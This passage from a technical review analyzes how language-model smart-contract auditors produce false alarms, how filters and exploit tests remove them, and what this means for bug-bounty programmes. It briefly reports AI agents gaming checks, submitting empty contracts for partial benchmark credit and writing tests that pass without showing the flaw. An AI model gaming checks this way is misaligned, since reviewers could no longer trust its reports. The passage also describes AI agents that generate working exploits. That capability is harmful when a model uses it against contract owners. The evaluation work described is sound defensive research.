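Six of the eight moved by one place or not at all. The totals for the thefts vary because some runs timed out or the grading failed. GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort moved from sixth to second, but it found only three more flaws than the same model at medium effort, which came sixth. Gemini's fall is more striking. Its EVMbench score may have been partly due to code it had seen in training, or it may have had a bad run on a small test.

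Peng and colleagues didn't measure how much each configuration's results vary between identical runs, so they can't tell the effect of a scaffold or setting from ordinary variation. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with skills three times in the same scaffold, and it found 97, 95 and 100 flaws. That range of five is wider than four of the six gaps between OpenCode and the developers' own scaffolds.

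## Why do these errors grow when auditing is large-scale and continuous?

The number of false alarms grows with the number of contracts scanned, even if the error rate per contract stays the same. If very few of 10,000 contracts have flaws, an auditor that wrongly flags 5% of safe contracts will raise about 500 false alarms, and nearly all its alarms will be false. Somebody has to sort them. Scanning the same contracts again next week will produce about 500 false alarms again, some of them new.

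Nobody appears to have published a record of the false alarms a language model raises over months of scanning smart contracts. The evidence that errors accumulate therefore comes mostly from arithmetic, along with a few short tests and accounts from projects that receive reports from other people's scans.

### Reasons to scan the same contracts again

An audit before launch covers one version of the code at one point in time. Developers then change the code, and attackers get better tools. In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Within a year, the share that agents could exploit in simulation rose from 2% to 56%. An AI audit at the start of that year was therefore a much weaker test than one at the end. People also discover weaknesses in old, unchanged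 code, as the Ethereum Foundation's researchers did with Tornado Cash in 2026.

Defenders may have little time to find a flaw before it is exploited. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, describe A1, an agent that writes exploits and tests them on a copy of the blockchain. They replayed past thefts against earlier and earlier states of the blockchain to find out when each flaw first became exploitable, which worked for 19 thefts. About half of the flaws had been exploitable for less than a day before the theft. The paper's text gives this as 24 days, but only 24 hours fits its figures for the effect of delay, in which a defender who waited a week would have missed about 60% of the thefts.

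With OpenAI's o3-pro, A1 had a 46.5% chance of producing a working exploit before the thief did if it started immediately, 27% if it started a day late and 21% if it started a week late. The paper's abstract reports a much steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the higher figures are only the chance that a run would finish in time, while the lower ones also include the chance that it would succeed.

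A weekly scan would therefore come too late for many of these flaws. A daily one would examine each contract 365 times a year.

### Base rates

The base rate is the share of scanned items that really contain a vulnerability. Call it *b*, and call the auditor's recall *r* and its false positive rate *f*. Assume for simplicity that each contract has at most one flaw. In a scan of *N* contracts, the auditor correctly flags *N* × *b* × *r* of them and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the correct alarms divided by all the alarms, so *N* cancels out:

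precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 10 of 10,000 contracts have a flaw, and the auditor has a recall of 66%, which is what GPT-5.5 achieved on EVMbench, and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 6.6 of the 10 flawed contracts and 499.5 of the 9,990 safe ones. That is about 7 real findings among some 506 alarms, a precision of 1.3%. The same auditor looks very different when flaws are more common:

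| Flawed contracts among 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,300 | 250 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 660 | 450 | 59% |
| 100 | 66 | 495 | 12% |
| 10 | 7 | 500 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 500 | 0.1% |

Precision falls in large scans because they usually reach contracts that are less likely to be flawed, not because scanning more contracts lowers it by itself. A team that pays for an audit often has new, complicated code that nobody has attacked yet, and EVMbench's repositories have three serious known flaws each on average. Contracts that have held money for years have survived many attackers, so precision measured on EVMbench would probably be far too high for them. David and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale when they planted fewer flaws and GPT-4's precision fell sharply.

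Better recall barely raises precision when flaws are this rare. An auditor that caught all 10 flawed contracts would still have a precision of only 2%. For half of its alarms to be real, the auditor in the example could wrongly flag no more than about one safe contract in 1,500. The example's 5% false-alarm rate is low compared with published results. In the October 2026 experiment on altered contracts, the model flagged something in 80% of the originals, and at that rate the scan would produce about 8,000 false alarms.

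The alarms are still useful, because a flagged contract in the example is 13 times as likely to be flawed as one picked at random. Someone with time to examine 500 contracts but not 10,000 would do well to start with the flagged ones, as long as they expect to find no flaws in almost all of them.

### Anthropic's scan of 2,849 contracts

Xiao and colleagues also scanned contracts with no known flaws, in simulation so that no real money moved. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed between April and October 2025 on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain compatible with Ethereum. They kept the 2,849 that were tokens of a standard type, had traded in September, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

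Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each had one attempt at every contract, and both found two previously unknown flaws. One contract had a function that should only have calculated a user's rewards but also credited the caller with tokens each time it was called. The other let anyone claim a token's trading fees if the token's creator hadn't named a recipient. Four days after the models found the second flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

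GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws, at a cost of $1,738 each, and the exploits were worth $1,847 each on average, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw. The scan would have lost money if GPT-5 had missed either flaw.

Two flaws in 2,849 contracts is a rate of 0.07%, close to the 0.1% in the example above. The true rate could be higher, since the agents may have missed others.

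The study gives no figure for false alarms. It counted an exploit only if running it increased the agent's balance by at least 0.1 of the blockchain's own currency, so mistaken ideas failed this test. If the agents had written ordinary audit reports instead and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe contracts, they would have produced about 142 false alarms. Checking each one for 10 minutes, as the SPECA team did, would take about 24 hours. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $2,400, or 11 times the total profit from both flaws.

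### False alarms over repeated scans

Suppose an auditor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each time it scans a safe contract, and the scans are independent. The chance that 30 daily scans all raise no alarm is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%, so after a month the contract has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. If the auditor instead makes the same mistakes every time, the chance stays at 5% however often it scans.

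Thirty scans of the 9,990 safe contracts in the example would raise about 15,000 false alarms. Those alarms would involve about 500 different contracts if every scan makes the same errors, and about 7,850 if the errors are independent from scan to scan.

Real auditors fall between these extremes because their runs partly overlap. Wu and colleagues' ten scans of Pillow produced only 1.8 times as many different findings as a single scan, whereas unrelated scans would have produced close to ten times as many. So most of the findings tended to recur across scans. However, some of them were real flaws, not false alarms, and Pillow isn't a smart contract.

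When a model repeats an error, developers can avoid reviewing it again only if there is a record of it. A model has no memory of earlier scans unless its scaffold supplies it, so a finding that a developer dismissed after one scan can return in the next as a new one. Software that compares the two reports may also fail to match the findings, because the model may describe the second one differently or attach it to another line.

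Real flaws, by contrast, run out. Suppose the owners in the example fix or empty the flawed contracts that the first scan finds, leaving an average of 3.4 undetected. If a second scan has an independent 66% chance of catching each one, it will find 2.2 of them, again among about 500 false alarms. A third scan will find 0.8. Precision drops from 1.3% to 0.4% and then to 0.15%, although the auditor is no worse. Nightly scans of unchanged contracts with an unchanged model will soon find almost nothing real. New code or a better model can raise precision again, which is a reason to scan after such changes instead of on a fixed schedule.

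### Longer code

The false positive rate per contract also rises with contract size. If an auditor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on each safe function, independently, it will wrongly flag 5% of contracts with five safe functions, 39% of those with 50 and 87% of those with 200. These figures assume a constant error rate per function, but that rate could also rise with length if the model loses track of the code. The evidence for this is thin. Trail of Bits' early trial suggested it, but on very small samples.

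In 2023, David and colleagues found that seven of their 52 attacked contracts were too long for the version of GPT-4 they used, which could take 32,000 tokens. When an auditor splits or cuts such a contract, the model judges code without seeing all of it. Current models can take much longer inputs. Hu and colleagues argue that these models still miss calls between files and dependencies on outside contracts, but don't measure how many errors this causes.

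Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured missed flaws, but not false alarms, in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*. They took 387 contracts with real vulnerabilities and changed how each was deployed, so that an agent had to trace the program across several blockchain addresses, but kept the main program the same. The share of cases in which three AI agents correctly identified the cause of the flaw fell from 23.5% to 6.6%. The agents often found the right contract but still missed the flaw.

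The rearrangement is meant to hinder thieves who scan contracts in bulk, but it would also hinder independent researchers who scan them to warn the owners. Auditors hired by the project would be less affected, because the project can give them the full source code and a map of the addresses.

### Machine time and checking time

Scanning is cheap. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real past thefts and reports that its best exploit writer, GPT-5.5 in Codex, cost $2.39 per case. Hu and colleagues say that auditing a 10,000-line project with an AI agent usually costs $15 to $50, and that Heimdallr can do it for as little as $2.31. Costs also fall as models improve. Xiao and colleagues report that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds over four generations of Claude models.

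Expert time doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Hu and colleagues warn that sorting through false warnings can take more work than a traditional audit. They tested three other language-model tools on 80 real projects and report that the tools either detected almost nothing or had a false positive rate above 97%.

Checking the alarms can cost less or more than the scan, depending on how long each alarm takes. Scanning the 10,000 contracts in the example at $1.22 each would cost $12,200. Checking the 506 alarms at 10 minutes each would take 84 hours and cost $8,400 at $100 an hour. At an hour each, it would take one person about three months of full-time work and cost $50,600. Ten minutes may be too little for a difficult contract, since the SPECA team spent that long on each finding and still submitted 21 with the same mistake.

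Gervais and Zhou built a simple economic model of bulk scanning. An attacker and a defender scan the same contracts with the same tool, at $3 per scan, and each has an even chance of finding a flaw first. One contract in 1,000 has a flaw. The attacker steals the contract's full value, *V*, so the attacker's expected profit per scan is 0.001 × *V* / 2 − $3, and the attacker breaks even when *V* is $6,000. The defender receives only 10% of *V* as a reward, so the defender breaks even when *V* is $60,000.

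The arithmetic is right, but several assumptions are too favourable to both sides. The $3 is meant to be a high estimate for o3-pro, but the paper reports an average cost of $3.59. The formula also assumes that the tool finds every flaw, whereas o3-pro succeeded in 54% of attempts. It leaves out human checking too. A1 needs little checking because it runs every exploit it writes, but a defender whose tool only writes reports would have to check them. The table applies these changes in turn, assuming that both sides find the same 54% of flaws and that checking costs the defender $100 per false alarm, with 5 false alarms per 100 scans.

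| Assumptions | Attacker breaks even at | Defender breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| $3.59 per scan | $7,200 | $72,000 |
| Also, 54% of attempts succeed | $13,000 | $132,000 |
| Also, the defender checks false alarms | $13,000 | $317,000 |

The gap widens from 10 times to 24 times because the attacker can use a simulation to discard the failures. Huang, Ji and colleagues describe the same imbalance, in which an attacker needs only one profitable flaw while a defender has to check every finding.

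But this "defender" is an outsider hunting for rewards. A project that scans its own contract protects the whole amount, so it doesn't face the tenfold disadvantage. A project with $10 million at stake could easily justify a few dollars per scan and some hours of checking. Rewards matter more for the many small contracts whose developers are anonymous or have moved on. Xiao and colleagues couldn't reach the developers of either contract in which their agents found new flaws.

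The A1 paper also claims, probably wrongly, that scanning with o3-pro stays profitable when one contract in 1,000 is flawed and the defender starts 30 days late. The caption of one of its charts puts the break-even point at six in 1,000, which fits the paper's formula better. Even with a seven-day delay, the chance of success is only 21%, and the paper's economic model caps revenue at $20,000 per exploit. If one contract in 1,000 is flawed, expected revenue is therefore at most $4.20 per contract scanned, while the cost is $3 in overheads plus the price of running o3-pro.

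### Overloaded bug bounty programmes

Many projects run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Bulk scanning has made reports easy to produce, but the programme's staff have to sort them. According to Dataconomy's *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (April 2026), Barry Plunkett, co-chief executive of the blockchain software company Cosmos Labs, said that submissions had risen by 900%, to between 20 and 50 a day, and that both valid and invalid reports had increased. If each report took 10 minutes to check, staff would spend between three and eight hours a day on them.

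Code4rena discourages submissions written by language models because so many are invalid, according to Huang, Ji and colleagues. Google has paused its bounty scheme for open-source software after a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to a headline on ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes, has added AI tools to help its customers check reports. But its chief executive also told Computing, in *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, that better AI-assisted reports were becoming more common.

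The best-documented case is curl, an open-source data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. It isn't a smart contract, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures on the reports it receives. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes how the project ended its bounty in January 2026 to reduce the number of poor reports. By April, the volume had still doubled again, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), though 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities. In May, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

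In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that they could rest. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since late October the maintainers have asked people to report less serious flaws in public, hoping that others will help sort them. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg describes a few overloaded maintainers facing an almost unlimited number of potential reporters, and warns newcomers that the project may already have seen their finding seven times.

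Invented flaws are no longer the main problem. Stenberg says that made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that the difficulty is now a high volume of accurate ones. On 5 November, a scanning service from Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
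| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for defects. The project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the vulnerability figure, but Stenberg still found that the scanner applied the label far too readily. The maintainers needed several days to assess the findings, and 11 of the bugs remained unfixed when he wrote.

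This pressure can also lead developers to change code for the wrong reasons. SRLabs describes a proposed change to OpenSC, a smart-card library, that replaced a function partly because it kept attracting automated warnings. One observer thought the change was meant to quiet the scanners, not fix a real weakness. Smart-contract developers who did the same would be altering audited code that holds money, and an unnecessary change could introduce a vulnerability. The suggested fix for the one completely wrong finding in curl's batch would have added the reported vulnerability to correct code.

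## How well do filters and second opinions remove false findings?

Software can filter findings before a person reads them. A filter can either run the supposed attack or only analyze the code, using fixed rules or a second review by a language model. In the tests with the clearest figures, filters that only analyze the code have removed between about half and nine-tenths of false findings, but most have also discarded some real flaws.

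### Early filters

*GPTScan* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name that uses conventional program analysis to check a language model's answers. The tool asks GPT-3.5 whether a function matches a description of one of ten types of flaw. One type occurs when a contract that pays rewards changes a user's balance before recording what the user has earned. GPT-3.5 was bad at judging the order of these steps and could flag a function whose developers had already fixed it. GPTScan therefore asks it only to point out the lines that perform the two steps, and a program checks which comes first. On 72 audited projects, checks like this cut the model's 647 matches to 221, and only three of the 426 discarded matches were real flaws. After GPTScan merged repeats, 40 of its 70 findings were correct (57% precision). It found 40 of the 48 known flaws of those ten types, including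 nine that it had discovered itself. It can only find types of flaw for which someone has written a description and a rule.

*Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes GPTLens, a system that uses GPT-4 as both auditor and critic. The auditor lists up to three possible vulnerabilities. The critic scores each one for correctness, severity and profit to an attacker, and GPTLens reports the one with the best score. The researchers tried several set-ups on 13 contracts with one labelled flaw each, three times per contract.

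| Set-up | Correct attempts, of 39 |
|---|---|
| One auditor, one finding | 13 |
| One auditor, random choice from up to three findings | 7 |
| One auditor, critic chooses | 18 |
| Two auditors, critic chooses | 23 |
| Two auditors, a perfect judge chooses | 29 |

The critic did much better than random choice but worse than a perfect judge. The paper's headline rise from 38.5% to 76.9% looks more favorable because it counts a contract as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded. The test can't show whether the critic would have cleared a safe contract, because all 13 contracts had flaws and GPTLens reported its best guess however low the score.

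### How Heimdallr raises and filters findings

Hu and colleagues, a different group, published Heimdallr in January 2026. Some of them work for the crypto firm Amber Group, and they offer the system as a service. Heimdallr groups a project's functions by the strength of the links between them, counting a direct call as 1 and shared data as 0.8. The model then merges any groups that serve the same purpose. If a group exceeds 32,000 tokens, the model drops standard library code, which was probably in its training data.

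The next stage looks for as many suspected flaws as possible. The model picks out risky functions, and Heimdallr adds the functions that call them, the functions they call and notes on similar past attacks. If the contract is a copy of a well-known protocol, Heimdallr also searches the web for recent attacks on that protocol. The model then audits the code under several hostile assumptions, such as an attacker who can borrow an almost unlimited sum or an outside contract that returns false results. For delicate arithmetic, it translates the code into equations, and a solver called Z3 looks for values that break them. It also checks whether one suspected flaw could make another exploitable. Each hypothesis names the function where the attack starts, the conditions it needs and the steps that lead to harm.

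Three filters then check the hypotheses. The first traces each supposed attack through the wider project. In the savings contract, for example, `_payOut` looks open to reentrancy, but this filter should detect the lock in `withdraw` and drop the finding. The next filter merges duplicates by comparing their meaning, keeps the version the model is most confident in, and attaches the others as alternative routes to the same flaw. It could wrongly merge two different bugs that have similar descriptions.

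The last filter discards attacks that depend on a dishonest developer or a failing outside service. This removes many unrealistic findings, but it might also discard a warning that an administrator has powers the project promised nobody would have.

Hu and colleagues tested Heimdallr with and without its filters on 30 Sherlock contests from 2025 onwards. They manually checked any findings that weren't in the contest's report and counted the valid ones as correct.

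| Model | Recall without filters | Recall with filters | Precision without filters | Precision with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 62% | 14% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 79% | 23% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 57% | 31% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 40% | 28% | 64% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 45% | 35% | 37% | 63% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 38% | 33% | 29% | 69% |

Filtering greatly improved precision for every model. For every 100 known flaws, the version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced about 400 findings before filtering, 92 of them correct, and 150 afterwards, 79 of them correct. The filters therefore removed about 235 false findings and 14 real ones. By the same calculation, they removed 74% to 89% of the false findings and 15% to 27% of the real ones across the six models.

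Hu and colleagues call the loss small and point out that 91.89% of the real findings the filters discarded were of medium or low severity, 8.11% were high and none were critical. Those percentages fit a total of 37 findings, three of them high. The absence of critical findings is reassuring, but missing three high-severity flaws could still cost a project a lot of money.

The Heimdallr paper's abstract reports that the tool can detect 92.45% of flaws for $2.31 per 10,000 lines of code, which combines the best figures from two versions. The version without filters detected 92.45% of flaws, but 77% of its findings were false. The version with filters cost $2.31 per 10,000 lines and detected 79%.

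### What a false positive rate above 97% means

Hu and colleagues call the three earlier tools they tested on 80 real projects practically unusable. Thieves had attacked 50 of the projects, and the other 30 were the Sherlock contests. The paper's false positive rates come from the contests alone and measure the share of findings that were false, so a rate of 97% doesn't mean that a tool flagged 97% of safe code.

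| Tool | Known flaws found | Findings that were false | Findings per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScan | 1.4% | 97.5% | 40 |
| LLMSmartAudit | 31.4% | 99.0% | 101 |
| Hound | 0.6% | 80.2% | 5 |

Few developers would read 101 findings to reach one real flaw. Hound had a better ratio but missed more than 99% of the flaws. By the same definition, Heimdallr's rate with filters was between 31% and 49%.

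But the comparison probably exaggerates Heimdallr's lead. GPTScan looks for only ten types of flaw, so it was bound to miss most of what contestants reported. Hu and colleagues also describe checking unmatched findings by hand only for Heimdallr. If they didn't do this for the other tools, any valid new flaws those tools found counted as false.

### SPECA's three gates

Kamba and colleagues take a more cautious approach, because a missed flaw in the software that runs Ethereum could split the network. SPECA's review stage can reject a finding on only three grounds, which they call gates. The first is that the code is dead, meaning that only tests call the function and outsiders can't. The second is that the attack needs data that can come only from a source the system is supposed to trust. The third is that the contest's rules exclude the problem. Code that looks deliberate is not a ground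 for rejection. An earlier version had two more gates, including one that judged whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, but these discarded some true minor findings and hardly improved precision.

In a rerun of the Ethereum contest, the gates removed 30 of 102 findings, 21 of them at the trust gate. According to SPECA's website, precision rose from 56.9% to 66.7%, and all 15 known flaws of high, medium or low severity remained.

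Those percentages correspond to 58 correct findings before the gates and 48 afterwards, so the gates seem to have removed about 20 false findings and 10 that counted as correct. The ten were presumably minor, since the 15 flaws survived, but the gates did reduce recall for findings outside those 15. Fifteen is also a small sample, and a filter that wrongly discarded one serious flaw in ten would still keep all 15 about 21% of the time. SPECA found only eight of the 15 automatically and needed expert help to find the rest.

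The trust gate depends on an accurate list of trusted sources. Under the mistaken assumption that the team used in the live contest, the gate would have let through all 21 reports that the organisers rejected on trust grounds.

### AuditAgent's confidence threshold

Nethermind's AuditAgent has a validation stage that examines each finding in several phases and removes those below a confidence threshold. On EVMbench, which has 120 known flaws, this stage reduced the number of findings from 3,230 to 798 and recall from 74% to 67%. AuditAgent therefore lost about eight known flaws while discarding about 2,400 findings. Deleting the same number at random would have lost about 67 known flaws, so the validation stage was able to tell many good findings from bad ones.

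Nethermind, which sells the tool, describes these counts in its text as flagged findings, which would include the correct ones, but in a chart caption as false positives. The difference hardly affects precision measured against the answer key, which rises from about 3% to 10% if the counts cover all findings and to 9% if they cover only false ones.

Even after validation, a developer would have about 20 reports to read per project. GPT-5.5 in Codex found almost as many of the known flaws with 274 findings in total and no separate filter. Some of AuditAgent's extra reports may describe real flaws that are missing from EVMbench's answer key, and so may some of the reports it discarded. Filtering could therefore have removed more than eight real flaws.

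In *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a similar system, SmartAuditFlow, in which a second prompt re-checks each finding and the system keeps only those whose confidence meets a threshold that developers choose. A higher threshold leaves fewer findings to read but discards more real flaws, so the best setting depends on how much harm a missed flaw would cause.

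Reading the 2,400 reports that AuditAgent discarded, at 10 minutes each, would take about 400 hours. That is roughly 50 hours for each known flaw among them, or about $5,000 at $100 an hour. The reports that Heimdallr discarded when using Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be much cheaper to search, since about one in 18 was real, or one for every three hours of reading. Reading them would be worthwhile for a project with millions of dollars at stake.

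Filtering gives only limited help to someone who scans thousands of contracts and can't check every alarm. In the earlier example of 10,000 contracts, a filter as good as Heimdallr's with Sonnet would reduce the 506 alarms to about 121, of which five or six would be real. That would save three-quarters of the checking, but 95% of the remaining alarms would still be false.

### Specialised prompts, fine-tuning and skills

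Another approach is to improve the first answer, so that there is less to filter. Zhang and colleagues wrote a separate GPT-4 prompt for each of 13 types of finding. Each prompt contains rules for that type and examples of vulnerable and safe code, with step-by-step explanations. In the reentrancy prompt, for instance, they wrote that `transfer` forwards too little gas for a second call. When GPT-4 misjudged a case during development, they added similar borderline cases to the prompt, repeating this until the results stopped improving. The explanations alone raised average accuracy from 85% to 91%.

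The prompts had an average recall of 92% on code from real audits, and they wrongly flagged about 13% of the code that lacked the flaw being tested for. (The paper's abstract implies 15%, but the figures for the 13 types of flaw average 13%.) This false-alarm rate is much lower than GPT-4's 40% in David and colleagues' test, although the two tests used different code and flaws. The prompts' rate ranged from zero for sandwich attacks, in which someone trades just before and just after a victim to profit from the price change, to 40% for missing events, where a contract fails to log an important change. Some of the flawed samples may have been used to develop the prompts, which would inflate the recall figure.

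The average precision of 91% is unlikely to hold in a real audit, where a much smaller share of the code would be flawed than in the test. The paper reports using at least as many safe samples as flawed ones, but its accuracy figures for reentrancy fit a test with about two flawed samples for every safe one. If only 5% of functions had a given flaw, a prompt with the average recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 27%. A safe function checked with all 13 prompts would get an average of 1.7 false alarms.

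Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on examples such as past audit findings. *Generative Large Language Model usage in Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, a 2025 survey, describes TrustLLM, which combines two fine-tuned models, a detector and a "reasoner", with two general-purpose models that rank and criticise their output. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier detector that improved with fine-tuning but say it was limited by the amount of training data and the range of flaws covered. Neither source gives the number of false findings that fine-tuning removes. Fine-tuning could also add some, because a model trained on mistaken audit findings, such as the four in EVMbench's answer key that OpenZeppelin rejected, might learn to make the same mistakes.

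Audit skills give a model guidance without changing the model itself. Of the 83 skills that Gao and colleagues collected, 46 include instructions to support findings with evidence or to check that an attacker could exploit them. But most models rarely or never opened the skills, so the guidance had little chance to help, and the models' precision barely changed.

GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits. Its precision rose in two of three comparisons and fell in the third. Across all three, 236 of the 742 findings it made without skills (31.8%) matched the answer key, compared with 292 of the 901 it made with them (32.4%).

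### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

A model that checks another model's findings may share its mistakes, especially if the two are the same model. The GPTLens paper argues that this matters less than it seems, because a critic only has to assess one claim about one function, which is easier than searching a whole contract for flaws. In one of its examples, GPT-4 reported reentrancy because it mistook a `Transfer` event for a call to another contract. When used as the critic, GPT-4 rejected the finding on the grounds that events only record data.

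Heimdallr's results support this argument. In each test, the same model raised and checked the findings, and the filters still removed at least 74% of the false ones. It is unclear how much of this came from checking being the easier task and how much from the extra information the filters had, such as the code that calls a suspicious function.

A second check may remove far fewer false findings than the first. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 71 false findings survived the first check for every 100 known flaws. If a second check made its mistakes independently, it would cut these to about 16 and raise precision from 53% to about 80%, but recall would fall to 67%. If the model made the same mistakes again, all 71 would remain. Hu and colleagues didn't test a second round of filtering or use a different model as the checker.

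In other tests, some mistakes persisted. In Snyk's experiment, all 25 runs of the Claude models reported a database flaw in a function that only logged text. Using another company's model doesn't always help, since several popular models wrongly flagged the harmless withdrawal function that used `transfer`. Telling the model about the gas limit, as Zhang and colleagues do in their prompt, may work better in that case than asking for another opinion.

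Human reviewers can also repeat a model's mistake. The SPECA team's own review missed the mistake about trust in its contest reports, probably because the team had given the model that idea. A checker is more useful if it has information that the auditor lacked or works in a different way. GPTScan's program analysis couldn't repeat GPT-3.5's mistake about the order of two lines, because it read the order directly from the code. But it could lose track of data that the code referred to by more than one name, which was the main reason GPTScan missed seven flaws in its tests.

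## Does requiring a working exploit or a proof settle whether a finding is real?

Requiring a working exploit or a proof settles many findings, but a successful test is more informative than a failed one. A test that steals money from a copy of the real contract is strong evidence of a flaw, as long as an attacker could create the same conditions. If nobody writes a successful test, the finding may be false, or the model may be bad at writing exploits. Testing also can't resolve a dispute about what the developers intended.

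### Reproducing the failure

The Ethereum Foundation's security team runs groups of AI agents on the software and contracts that the network depends on. The agents have found real bugs, including one that let outsiders remotely crash part of the network's messaging software. Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, writes that the team spent much less effort finding bugs than separating the real ones from those that only seemed plausible. The team's most important rule is that a candidate doesn't count as a finding until a self-contained test makes the real code fail, and the test must work for someone who didn't write it.

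For each candidate, an agent fills in six fields. The examples here use the savings contract without its lock.

| Field | What the agent states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An entry point that an attacker can reach | The public `withdraw` function |
| Invariant | The property that must hold | Nobody can take out more than they put in |
| Mechanism | How the property might break | The recipient calls `withdraw` again before its balance becomes zero |
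| Success | An observable sign of failure | A caller who deposited 1 ether ends up with more |
| Reproducer | A test that runs against the real code | Other customers deposit 10 ether, then the attacker deposits 1 and withdraws |
| Deduplication key | A label that stops two agents from chasing the same bug | `withdraw-reentrancy` |

An agent that has to name an observable sign of failure can't just report that code looks risky. In this test, the attacker finishes with 11 ether on the contract without a lock but gets back at most 1 ether on the version with a lock, so the candidate on the locked version never becomes a finding.

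Blockchains suit this kind of test unusually well. Every computer on the network has to get the same result from the same transactions, so a test that starts from the same state always gives the same answer. Peng and colleagues point out that testers can also copy real deployments into an isolated environment. They can then run the supposed attack against the contract's actual code and balances without affecting real money. If the finding is about theft, testers only need to compare balances before and after the attack.

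Auditors already write such tests by hand, though they often lack the time. *PoCo* (Andersson and Hobbelhagen, 2025) describes an agent that turns an auditor's written finding into a runnable test, and evaluates it on 23 real reports.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Baxevanis warns that agents write useless tests as quickly and confidently as good ones. He describes three kinds that his team sees repeatedly.

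Some tests crash only a program's debug build, which has extra checks for developers. In the version that users run, the number that caused the crash wraps around and the program keeps running. A contract test can be misleading in a similar way if it uses a different version of Solidity from the deployed contract. For example, a test under version 0.7 could show a dangerous wraparound that version 0.8 prevents.

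Other tests construct an internal value that no real input could produce, because earlier code would reject it. In the savings contract, only `withdraw`, which has a lock, calls the internal function `_payOut`. A test could add a public function that calls `_payOut` directly and then empty the contract, but an attacker couldn't do that to the deployed version. Foundry, the toolkit that most of these systems use, also lets a test act as any address or set any balance. A test that acts as the administrator shows only what the administrator can do.

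In formal verification, where a program checks a mathematical proof about code, a theorem can be true but too weak to show that the code is safe. Suppose an agent proves that a customer's recorded balance is always zero when `withdraw` finishes. This holds even if the contract has no reentrancy lock and a thief can withdraw several times before the balance is set to zero. To rule out this theft, the agent has to prove a stronger theorem, that nobody can withdraw more than the contract owes them.

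*Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes KASS, a group of agents that plans an attack on a reported flaw, writes a test and repairs the test if it fails. The researchers tried it on 11 contracts with publicly registered vulnerabilities. All 11 tests passed, but two did not demonstrate the vulnerability. One set up balances and asserted that an overflow had happened, without calling the vulnerable function. The other contained only reasoning about the contract's arithmetic. The researchers caught both by reading the tests and logs themselves.

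A badly designed success check can accept a finding that isn't real. An early version of CyberChainBench gave partial credit to any exploit that compiled, and agents submitted empty contracts to collect it. Huang and colleagues now give credit only for measurable profit. One of the entries that OpenZeppelin rejected from EVMbench's answer key came with a test that read an investor's balance partway through a payment, when the balance was out of date. The test didn't show that the investor could keep any extra money.

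Running the same test on a repaired version of the code, where it should fail, would catch many of these mistakes. It would have exposed both of KASS's empty tests, because a test that never calls the vulnerable function gives the same result before and after the repair. ExploitBench, a benchmark built on Chrome's JavaScript engine, uses this comparison for its easier levels (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

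False passes matter most in bulk scans. In the earlier example of 10,000 contracts, the auditor raised about 506 alarms, of which 6.6 were real. Suppose a model then tries to write an exploit for each alarm and succeeds on 54% of the real flaws, the rate that o3-pro achieved on past thefts. The share of surviving alarms that are real then depends almost entirely on how often a false alarm gets a passing test.

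| False alarms that pass | Real findings left | False findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 1% | 3.6 | 5 | 42% |
| 5% | 3.6 | 25 | 12% |

Even in the 5% row, precision is far higher than the 1.3% for unfiltered alarms. But the check also discards three real flaws in every row.

### Static patterns, a written test and execution

Susan and colleagues propose a way to produce such tests systematically, in the 2025 paper that also describes the harmless `transfer` withdrawal. Their method has three stages:

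1. A program built on Slither looks for the ingredients of one type of flaw. For reentrancy, these are a call to another contract followed by a change to stored data. If they are absent, the analysis stops.
2. A language model fills in a test template written for that type of flaw, using the details that the program extracted.
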